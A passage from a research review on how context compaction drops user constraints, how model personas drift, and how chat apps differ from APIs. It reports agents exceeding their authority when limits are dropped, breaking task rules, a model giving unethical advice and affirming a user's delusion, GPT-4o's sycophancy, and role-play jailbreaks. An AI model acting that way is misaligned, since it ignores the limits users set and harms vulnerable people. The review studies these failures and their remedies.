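| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's default prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% figure is an average over these methods and three weaker ones, so it depends heavily on which methods the test included. GPT-5.4-mini kept 50% on average and the other methods together kept 6%, even though GPT-5.4-mini's histories were more than twice as long.

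The summary prompt also affects what gets lost. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, and Anthropic's doesn't. With that heading, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every constraint in the research tasks but did worse in the chats.

The chat results may overstate how often constraints are lost in an ordinary conversation. Each history joined about 128 separate chats on related topics, so a summarizer could reasonably have treated a rule from the first chat as out of date. But constraints also disappeared from research histories that came from a single task. In another test, on 126 constraints that people wrote in real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6%.

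### Length, position and wording

Summaries of shorter histories lost fewer constraints. In the tool-use records, the best open-model method kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens but only 36% at 100,000. The summaries were only slightly longer for longer histories. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens for the shorter histories and 631 for the longer ones. At 100,000 tokens, the summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the original. The summary in AWS's example was only about 51 times shorter, so a product that compresses less may lose less.

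Constraints stated later in the conversation survived more often. The same method kept 36% of those in the first message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the instruction to summarize, which comes after the history. Halving the history raised the figure for the first message to 59% but left the last almost unchanged at 81%, which fits that explanation. Ground rules that a user states only at the start of a chat are therefore more likely to be lost. Repeating a constraint helped, but the benefit levelled off by about 30 repetitions.

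Users can also make a constraint more likely to survive by wording it emphatically. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded constraints in the tool-use records. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised this to 18.5%, and calling the constraint important raised it to 22%. Doing both raised it to 24%, which still left about three quarters of the constraints lost.

### Effective retention

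A summary can include a rule that the model then ignores, and a model can comply by chance with a rule it never received. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave a model a situation in which the constraint mattered, and measured how often it chose the compliant response. Effective retention compares these compliance rates:

ER = (compacted − no constraint) / (upper bound − no constraint)

"Compacted" is the compliance rate when the model receives a summary of a history that contained the constraint. "No constraint" is the rate when the model receives a full history that never contained the constraint. The upper bound is the rate when the constraint comes after the summary, directly before the test question.

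Suppose an assistant asks before deleting files in 40% of tests without being told to. It asks in 90% of tests when the instruction comes directly before the question, and in 55% after compaction. Effective retention is (55 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 30%. The raw rate of 55% makes the summary look more useful than it was, because the assistant would have asked in 40% of tests anyway.

In the tool-use records, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt had an effective retention of 28%. The upper bound of that scale is hard to reach, however. Even when the model received the full history, with the constraint in the first message, it complied 65% of the time, or 36% on the same scale. Most of the shortfall in this multiple-choice test therefore came from the constraint being so far back in the history, and compaction made it somewhat worse.

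Compaction did more damage when the model could write its own reply or use tools than when it answered multiple-choice questions. On six of the constraints, the model complied in 73% of tests with the full history, 32% after compaction, and 28% when it had never received the constraint. These tests are closer to how people use assistants, so the multiple-choice results may understate the harm.

Small differences in effective retention mean little, because methods that kept none of the constraints still scored up to 8%. They probably did so because the "no constraint" rate was measured with a long history and the compacted rate with a short one.

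### Keeping rules outside the summary

The best remedy in these tests was to keep rules in a list separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to the list. After compaction, the software put the list after the summary. The model caught 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Telling the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint worked less well, with at most 38% surviving in the chats.

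As described, the extractor only adds to its list, so a product would also need a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether the shorter context or the missing rules caused agents to exceed their authority. In four areas where this happened often, agents exceeded their authority in 87% of cases when the compacted context left out the limits on their actions, but never when it kept those limits or when they had the full context. Compaction can evidently be safe if it preserves the right sentences, but a general summarizer may not identify them. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that compaction condensed unlabeled safety rules as much as the surrounding text.

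How a product presents a saved rule also affects whether the assistant follows it. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), an assistant received notes from a user's earlier sessions. It satisfied 18 of 19 constraints when the notes appeared as instructions still in force, but only 8 of 20 when they appeared as a list of key points. The samples are small, but they suggest that a summary can weaken an instruction by rewording it as a fact about the user.

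### How good task scores can hide lost rules

Developers usually judge an agent by whether it completes its task, which it can do even after forgetting how the user wanted it done. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding computer programs and training small language models, with compaction triggered at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and 2 at the highest, but its scores changed little. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6, which compacted less often, also changed little. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored only 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

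The agents rebuilding programs had three rules, which banned copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Part of this increase may be due to differences between models, because GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and accounts for many of the later compactions, while Opus 4.6 dropped only 0.51 and compacted less often.

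Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the files the agents were working on. An agent that forgets what it has built can read its own code, but the rules were only in the conversation. In an ordinary chat, the user's wishes are often only in the conversation too.

In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries did much better, keeping 81% of 269 user constraints, or 75.5% according to a second judge model. Many of these constraints described the software itself, and the summaries lost only 6% of requests for particular features, compared with 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could do or change. Wang and colleagues' test is harder because they put one rule, usually unrelated to the task, at the start of a very long history. The loss rate in a consumer chat app could fall anywhere between the two results.

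How often a lost rule leads to a violation is less certain. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and so could a similar one in the program-building tasks. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, whereas in the inbox experiment every email gave the agent another chance to break the rule. Violations also have other causes. Of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction.

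### Why no summary is safe for every question

Better prompts and longer summaries can reduce these losses, but they can't guarantee that a summary will be enough for whatever the user asks next. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument for this. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Since compaction discards information, two different histories can have the same summary:

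C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Two different conversations can produce the same summary. If the right answer to a later question depends on which conversation took place, the model can't tell from the summary how to answer. Suppose a woman is editing her memoir with an assistant. In one chat, she asks it to check with her before cutting any paragraph. In another, she asks this only for the first chapter. Both summaries might record only that she wants to approve cuts. If she then asks the assistant to tighten chapter five, it should check with her in the first chat and go ahead in the second, but the summary doesn't show which instruction she gave.

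The argument doesn't establish how often such questions arise, and it applies only if the summary is all the model can use. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must remember a growing series of coin tosses. A summary with a fixed maximum size must eventually lose some results, but the agent could still look them up in a stored copy of the history.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question about size. It describes compaction as a game in which a method must shorten a history before the next question is known. In the selection version, the method can only choose which items to keep, as truncation does. In the generation version, it can write any message up to the size limit, as a summarizer does.

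The generation version is equivalent to a standard computer science problem called one-way communication. Alice knows the history and sends Bob a single message, and Bob must then answer a question that Alice didn't know in advance. For a given set of questions and an acceptable error rate, the shortest adequate summary is exactly as long as the shortest adequate message. Known limits on the length of such messages therefore apply to summaries, no matter how capable the model that writes them.

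A generated summary can also need less space than a selection of items from the history. Suppose a history can contain any subset of 1,024 possible items, each of which takes 10 bits to name. A summary can use one bit per possible item to record whether it is present, or 1,024 bits in total. A method that must keep the items themselves needs up to 10,240 bits to avoid mistakes.

Tirmazi and colleagues compared Anthropic's compaction service with these limits. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that, after compaction, it would only have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or roughly 1,800 characters. Claude got 51% to 56% of the questions wrong, about as bad as random guessing. With the full list, it got 2% wrong. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for this kind of question, would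 get about a third wrong at the same size as the summaries. The summaries described the list in general terms, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about hockey in Quebec, which gave Claude little help with individual addresses.

Summaries tend to keep general patterns. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), they lose specific numbers, exceptions to rules and fine distinctions first. The test of memorizing 15,000 web addresses is therefore more relevant to long records full of exact details than to typical chatbot requests.

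The summarizers left out side constraints because of how they selected content, not because they lacked space. "Ask before deleting" is only a few tokens long and would have fitted in any of the summaries that Wang and colleagues tested. A separate list of constraints could therefore largely solve the problem.

### Different summaries of the same history

A model can also leave out different things each time it summarizes the same text. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarize the same text ten times with the same prompt. The table gives the variation in length as the standard deviation divided by the average. It also gives a separate model's score for how similar the summaries are in meaning, where 1 is identical.

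| Model | Length variation, 4,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | Similarity, 4,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 25% | 43% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20% | 69% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 172% | 0.73 | 0.49 |

For all four models, summaries of the longest text varied more than summaries of the shortest, though the variation rose and fell at the lengths in between. Newer hosted models may be more consistent.

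As the input grew from 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. Cim and colleagues conclude that asking for more detail made little difference, but their figures for gpt-oss-120B don't fully support this. In one test, its summaries grew from 0.8% of the input with a concise prompt to 4.2% with a very detailed one. Summarizing the history in separate blocks was a more reliable way to keep more information, although longer summaries save less space.

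This variation means that, after compaction, an assistant could retain different details for two users with identical chats. If a researcher compacts a conversation once and the assistant becomes less friendly, the cause may be that particular summary rather than compaction in general. To find out how compaction usually affects the assistant, researchers need several summaries of the same conversation and several replies from each.

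### Tone and relationship

These studies mostly test facts and instructions. Wang and colleagues count tone as an output constraint, but their three examples are about bullet points, a fixed closing sentence and writing numbers as words. Salle and colleagues have a category for tone and style preferences, but their main findings concern other kinds of instruction. The claim that compaction also weakens an assistant's voice or its sense of a shared history with the user is therefore an inference.

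*Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (2026) notes that ordinary summaries of conversations leave out how the participants' emotions develop. For example, a summary could record that a user's father died but omit that the user had begun joking about him again, so the assistant's next reply might be too solemn. *ZifaMem* (2026), a study of memory for AI companions, notes that earlier research concentrated on facts and consistent user profiles. In the study, models given a structured record of the user's preferences and emotions tended to write replies that scored higher for emotional intelligence. This suggests that the form of the record can affect an assistant's manner, but the study didn't measure what compaction removes.

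*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compared answers based on a full conversation with answers based on a compressed version. Compression reduced average satisfaction by only 0.01 points, but almost a third of the answers were materially different. They may have changed because, for example, compression dropped the user's hesitation or presented the assistant's suggestions as settled facts, but the experiment didn't establish which of these mattered. An assistant may therefore stay just as helpful after compaction and still give different advice. The comparison didn't isolate changes in tone.

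In long coding sessions, Ding and colleagues found that compaction neither reliably reset nor amplified persona drift. This is evidence against assuming that compaction always makes an assistant blander, but it may not apply to a chat where the user and assistant have spent hours developing a playful style.

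## Persona drift measured with the context known

Researchers measure how much a model's manner changes without reminders, truncation or compaction by running an open model on their own machines or sending text through an API, so that no consumer app adds or removes text.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. Two copies of one chatbot talked for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be joyful. Afterwards, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it could only have picked up from the partner's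 messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the persona drifted because the model was giving less attention to its system prompt. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. In a smaller LLaMA 2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This drop coincided with the persona drift, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. The models are now obsolete, but later researchers still test drift by asking a question in a copy of the conversation.

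### Finding the usual manner inside a model

*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, measures drift inside the model instead of in its replies. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates a model's ordinary manner from the other characters it can play. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed the same steps for each:

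1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A judge model sorted the answers, and the researchers discarded those in which the model hadn't taken on the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role.
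4. They did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself, and subtracted the average of the roles.

The result is the axis:

v = (average as itself) − (average of the roles)

The position of any later reply is the projection of its activations onto v, or how far they lie in that direction. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant manner.

The axis also affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to fully adopt an assigned role. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real name, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Pushing the activations toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to prompts that use role-play to get around their safety training.

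### Which conversations drift

The researchers then had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, of up to 15 turns each. The model under test had no system prompt, so its input contained only the conversation. It stayed within its usual range in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like chats and philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern with each of the three models that played the user.

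In *The Assistant Axis*, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. These results only partly fit the idea of drift as a slow slide in which each turn starts from where the last one ended. The paper concludes that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. This may overstate that message's influence, because messages in one conversation resemble each other, so the latest one also reflects the subject of the whole chat.

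Better evidence against one-way drift comes from a conversation whose first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Qwen moved far from its usual manner and gave unethical advice. The role stayed in the context but lost much of its effect as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen moved back toward its usual manner. When the user finally asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

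Other conversations got steadily worse. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen was cautious at first, but when the user later mentioned worried relatives, it answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." No operator had removed a safety instruction or added a summary that endorsed the theory.

To test whether the internal shift contributed to such replies, the researchers limited how far the activations could move:

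h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, ⟨h, v⟩ is its projection and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5, the rule raises a projection of 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 8 unchanged. When the researchers replayed the sentience conversation with this limit and the same user messages, Qwen gave more measured answers and stopped encouraging the user's belief. In tests on role-play jailbreaks, the limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four ability tests. The internal position therefore seems to be part of the cause of these behaviors, at least in Qwen and Llama, the two models tested with the limit.

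None of the three models was a frontier model, none reasoned before answering, and most of the users were simulated. The study gives good evidence that a model's persona can drift outside a product, but little evidence of how often this happens in the assistants people use today.

### Testing models on recorded coding sessions

Ding and colleagues tested many more models, with much longer conversations. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who had used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, mostly for programming but sometimes for manuscripts and other documents. At set points they copied the conversation, added one unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later measurements.

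The main results use five questions about the model's relationship to code, such as whether it gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each answer from 0, for a definite answer with no hedge, to 3, for the hedged reply typical of an assistant, such as that it has no personal preferences. Asked for its favourite language, one model chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

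Any long input might change a model's answers, whatever it contains. Ding and colleagues therefore asked the same questions after filler, meaningless text with the same length and the same division into turns. The drift gap is the difference between the two scores:

Δ(t, M) = (1/|P|) Σₚ [J(filler) − J(session)]

M is the model, t the point in the session, P the set of questions, and J the average score for question p over repeated tests. If a model scores 2.4 after filler and 1.7 after the session, the gap is 0.7. A positive gap means the session moved the model further from the standard assistant's manner than filler did.

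Testing every model on every session would have cost too much, so the comparison of 23 models used a single Claude Code session of 9,643 steps. A step is one message from either side, including tool calls and their results. The tests across all 57 sessions mainly used Claude Sonnet 5.

In the comparison of models, 17 of the 23 had a gap of at least 0.30 points, a tenth of the scale. Most figures are averages over 12 points in the session. These six models show the range of results:

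| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Mistral Small | 2.75 | 2.48 | +0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap can be misleading without the underlying scores. Opus 4.1 had no drift by this measure, but it stated preferences freely even after filler, so its score could not have fallen much. GPT-4o counts as one of the 17, although its answers after the session were still closer to the standard manner than most models' answers after filler.

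The models also retained basic facts about themselves. Questions such as "Who are you?" produced an average gap of only 0.09 in a group of models that drifted, and simple factual questions produced no gap in 21 of 22 models. The sessions mainly changed how readily a model talked about its tastes, experiences and relationship with the user. Whether this is a fault depends on the provider, which might be happy for its model to have a favourite programming language.

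Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models without relying on a judge, by asking for a single command with no introduction. In the main session, the median reply was 2 to 8 times as long as after filler, and the models broke the format more often. The session had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the required format was exact, such as one word or a fixed line of code.

For most of the 23 models, the gap doesn't quite measure drift in their own conversations, because a Claude model had written the assistant's side of the session. A GPT or Gemini model was continuing another model's replies and may have been copying Claude's manner, much as Li and colleagues' chatbot copied its partner. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how all 23 models drift in their own sessions.

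### How large the change is, and when it begins

Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 points according to the main judge. Four other judge models also rated the answers, and the five averages ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. Together they gave a gap of 0.037 points, about 1% of the scale, so it is doubtful whether Sonnet 5 drifted at all on average.

Differences between models are more reliable. Every judge found more drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 had almost none. Newer models evidently don't all drift less than older ones.

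In the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. In closer measurements of the start of the main session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 never developed a clear gap.

The particular session's history hardly mattered either. Shuffled text from real sessions, or text from an unrelated session, had about the same effect as the true history. The models seem to have been reacting to the kind of text they were given, and a small amount was enough to produce the effect.

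Most of these measurements used a fixed amount of text from the session, apparently about 30,000 characters, so a model measured near step 9,000 had not necessarily received all 9,000 steps. Ding and colleagues repeated some tests with the full text as a check. The average change from beginning to end was 0.01 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.17 to +0.18.

Real sessions lowered the score in this test by 0.20 points compared with filler and by 0.68 compared with a further control, an empty context. Filler alone accounts for about 70% of the difference from a fresh chat. Filler is the right control for isolating the effect of coding sessions, but a user who compares a long chat with a new one would see both effects at once.

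Ding and colleagues compared the gap before and after 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03 points, with an uncertainty range of −0.074 to +0.019. They had decided beforehand to treat anything within 0.08 of zero as no meaningful change, and the whole range fell inside that margin. This result would make sense if unrelated coding text affects a model as much as the real history does, since replacing that history with a summary then shouldn't change much while the coding continues.

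In the main session, the measurement after each compaction came 100 steps later. Three of the four Claude models had developed a gap within 25 steps of coding, so a brief return to their usual manner right after compaction could have ended before it was measured.

### The anchor and its placebos

Ding and colleagues also tried to restore the model's usual manner with an exchange of about 78 tokens, called an anchor. A user message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, a sense of continuity between sessions or opinions about the user, and the assistant replies "Understood." A second user message asks for a single command with no commentary, and the assistant gives one. The researchers write both sides of the exchange and insert it once, between the session and the test question.

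This four-message insertion raised nearly every model's score almost to the top of the scale. To find out why, Ding and colleagues tested Sonnet 5 on ten sessions with other insertions. The placebos had the same four-message structure but did not mention the model's identity.

| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
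| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions before and after the session, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's improvement, so part of the effect is a generic reset that any short, orderly exchange can cause. This reset may explain the whole effect on strict output formats that the anchor never mentions. Sonnet 5 followed those formats 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 90% with the anchor and 89% with the placebo about unit conversions.

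The rest of the improvement probably comes from models following the anchor's instruction. According to the anchor, the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one of the test questions is what kind of code it finds most beautiful. A model that follows the anchor will give the hedged answer that scores 3, whether or not it has drifted. Opus 4.1 showed no drift, but the anchor still gave it a manner it didn't have before. Its score went from 0.93 to 2.77 with the anchor, compared with 0.88 after filler.

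The anchor's effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still had top scores after 20 further exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the top for about 100 messages, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. In the experiment with the ADHD student, reminders wore off within a few messages, but each one stayed in the input for only one reply. The anchor stayed in the history, along with an assistant message accepting it.

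### Do models drift when they write code?

The two studies appear to contradict each other. In one, coding kept models close to their usual manner, while in the other it moved most of them away from it. They differ in several ways at once:

| | *The Assistant Axis* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three open models | 23 models, and later several newer ones |
| Conversation | New chats of up to 15 turns | Recorded sessions of up to thousands of steps |
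| Earlier replies | Written by the model under test | Usually written by another model |
| Measurement | Activations during coding replies | Answers to personal questions after coding |
| Comparison | The model's usual range | The same model after filler |

The choice of models explains some of the disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B was stable in both studies. But Qwen 3 32B stayed in its usual range in the short coding chats, yet had an average gap of 0.47 after the 57 recorded sessions, and the gap was positive in every session.

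Ding and colleagues suggest that session length explains the difference, since their sessions run to thousands of steps and the earlier study stopped at 15 turns. But three of the four Claude models they examined closely had drifted by step 25, and the gap then stayed much the same, which counts against this explanation. They didn't trace the first steps for Qwen, so length could still matter for that model.

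The measurements are a more likely reason. A model can write code in its usual manner and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. In *The Assistant Axis*, technical questions kept the model in its usual manner, while messages such as demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Ding and colleagues interrupted technical work to ask a personal question, so they may have detected a change that the coding replies didn't show.

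Ding and colleagues also tested the connection between the two measures directly. After a coding context, they pushed Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end of the axis. The position on the axis recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. The two studies were therefore measuring different things, at least in Qwen and at the one layer they adjusted. Asking their five questions at the end of an ordinary 15-turn coding chat would be a simple way to resolve the remaining uncertainty.

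### What the recorded sessions leave out

The coding sessions came from commercial products, whose hidden text could have affected the results. Claude Code saves each session in a file on the user's computer, but Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, found that this file omitted the system prompt and tool definitions the model received. To get them, Zechner had to intercept Claude Code's requests to Anthropic.

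The intercepted requests also contained text that Claude Code had attached to the user's first message, with a note that "this context may or may not be relevant to your tasks". Both this text and the system prompt changed between versions of the program. For example, Anthropic added an instruction to avoid emojis in 2025.

Other material in the file is easy to miss or misread. According to *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, an unofficial guide, attachments such as pasted files are recorded on separate lines, which most programs for reading session files skip. The file also holds details the model never received, such as how long a tool took to run. According to *claude code transcript format*, another unofficial guide, Claude Code inserts text after a compaction, and the file records that text as a user message. A researcher who relied on the label would count it as something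 the person had typed.

Ding and colleagues don't say whether they restored the system prompts, or how they treated attachments and reminders. This doesn't undermine the basic comparison, because they sent the test inputs themselves and no coding tool could add anything at that stage. If the model answers differently after a real session than after filler, the recorded text still caused the change.

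Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift as Codex sessions in the same model. This difference could reflect the model that wrote the original replies, the tool's system prompt or the people who used the tool. If the replay left out the system prompt, that limits what can be concluded about the products. Some of Claude Code's influence would remain, because the original assistant wrote its replies under Claude Code's instructions, but the omission may also have removed something that would have kept the model steady.

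### When two models talk to each other

Earlier replies seem to pull a model towards their style. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* examines this in debates between two models, using instructions the researchers wrote. The models took opposite sides on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning to measure how far apart the replies were.

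They first had each model debate a copy of itself. The debates began in much the same place, but each model then moved towards its own end region, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar places. The researchers call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with physical systems that settle into the same state from different starting points.

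The researchers' score for how well the regions are separated is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies, and the researchers take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But that distance always includes the spread within both groups of replies, so the score exceeds 1 whatever the data. Two models whose replies were scattered equally widely over the same region would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2. The repeated runs are more convincing, though a stricter test would disturb a conversation and check whether it returned to the same region.

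When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards the region where its partner's replies usually ended up, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27%. Models paired with Haiku also started to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku already did when it debated a copy of itself.

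In a hosted chat the partner is usually a person, so these debates can't show how strongly a user's style affects the assistant. They do give another reason to expect the same model to end up sounding different with different users, even if the operator's hidden text is identical.

### What models do without an app around them

A model's manner can change even without reminders, truncation or compaction. The change depends heavily on the model and the topic of the conversation. When researchers tracked it through long coding sessions, it came early and then levelled off, so the number of turns is a poor guide to how much the model's manner has changed.

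In the emotional and philosophical conversations in *The Assistant Axis*, the drifting models became warmer, more intimate and more willing to agree. In the coding sessions, models became more open about their supposed tastes. Users of the Claude app complain of the opposite change, from playful to formal and critical. None of these studies measured criticism or coldness, and their conversations may not resemble the ones that users complained about. Still, the drift found in the studies doesn't explain that change well, whereas an inserted instruction to be more critical would.

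## The same model tested in the chat app and through the API

Researchers can measure what an app contributes by running the same conversations in the app and through the API, then comparing the replies. If the model is the same in both, any difference beyond chance must come from the app. Two audits have made this comparison in detail. One used 20-turn conversations and the other asked single questions in fresh chats, so they support different conclusions about long conversations.

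### Twenty turns with a trusting user

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the app and through the API. They used the same 14 opening messages for each of the four combinations, giving 56 conversations. The openings concerned conspiracies, experiences typical of mania or psychosis, and speculative ideas such as AI consciousness. In one, the user had slept for two hours and believed elevators were responding to their thoughts.

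Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. Its instructions described a trusting "seeker" who isn't very articulate, writes in lower case, and may be led into delusional thinking but shouldn't start it. The course of each conversation therefore depended heavily on the assistant. In the app tests, research assistants copied the messages by hand between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT. They used paid Plus accounts, with temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next. In the API tests, a program passed the messages between the two models.

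Two research assistants graded every reply, and GPT-5 graded them separately. They looked for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total strength per reply, using the human graders' ratings.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
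| All harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Escalation | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harmful advice | 1.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's harmful score was 1.7 times as high through the API as in the app, and its helpful score was about an eighth as high. A researcher who tested it only through the API would have concluded that GPT-4o almost never referred a troubled user to outside help.

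For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and went the other way, with the app doing slightly worse. This reversal may be noise. The two scores for harmful behaviour differ by 0.31 points, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.42. The difference in helpful behaviour is larger, but falls just short of statistical significance if the two sets of conversations are treated as independent. The GPT-4o gap is much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

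The two research assistants who graded the replies agreed only moderately. Their scores for each reply had a correlation of 0.52 for total harmful and total helpful behaviour, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on referrals to help (0.68), but poorly on sycophancy (0.21) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09), so the sycophancy figures are less trustworthy than the referral figures. Each agreed more with GPT-5, the third grader, than with the other research assistant. Averaging over 280 replies in each combination should cancel out much of the random disagreement, and the main results hold with any of the three graders.

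### How the gap changed during the conversation

From the first replies, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated more through the API than in the chat app. The gap then shrank, and the scores were about the same after turn 15. GPT-5's API and app scores did not converge in this way.

A research assistant described one GPT-4o conversation in the app as calming for about five turns, with advice to seek professional help, before it began to escalate rapidly around turn 7. On average, GPT-4o's referrals to help followed a similar pattern, peaking at turn 4 and then declining. GPT-5 in the app made few referrals at first and more as the conversation went on, peaking near the end. The averages for whole conversations, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-5, barely reflect this difference in timing.

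GPT-4o's replies in the app became more like its API replies as the chat grew. This suggests that something in the app restrained the model early on and then lost its effect, as a system prompt might when the chat history outweighs it. The comparison therefore gives some support to calling the change persona drift, as someone who read only the app transcripts probably would. If the app had added more and more corrective text, or a late reminder to be more critical like the one Claude users complain about, its replies should have moved away from the API's.

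### What the app may have changed

Kirgis and colleagues couldn't see the effective context, so they can't say which part of the product caused the gap. The possible causes they list include different training, a hidden system prompt, tools, safety filters, a compressed version of the weights, and routing, which means sending a message to a different model from the one the user chose.

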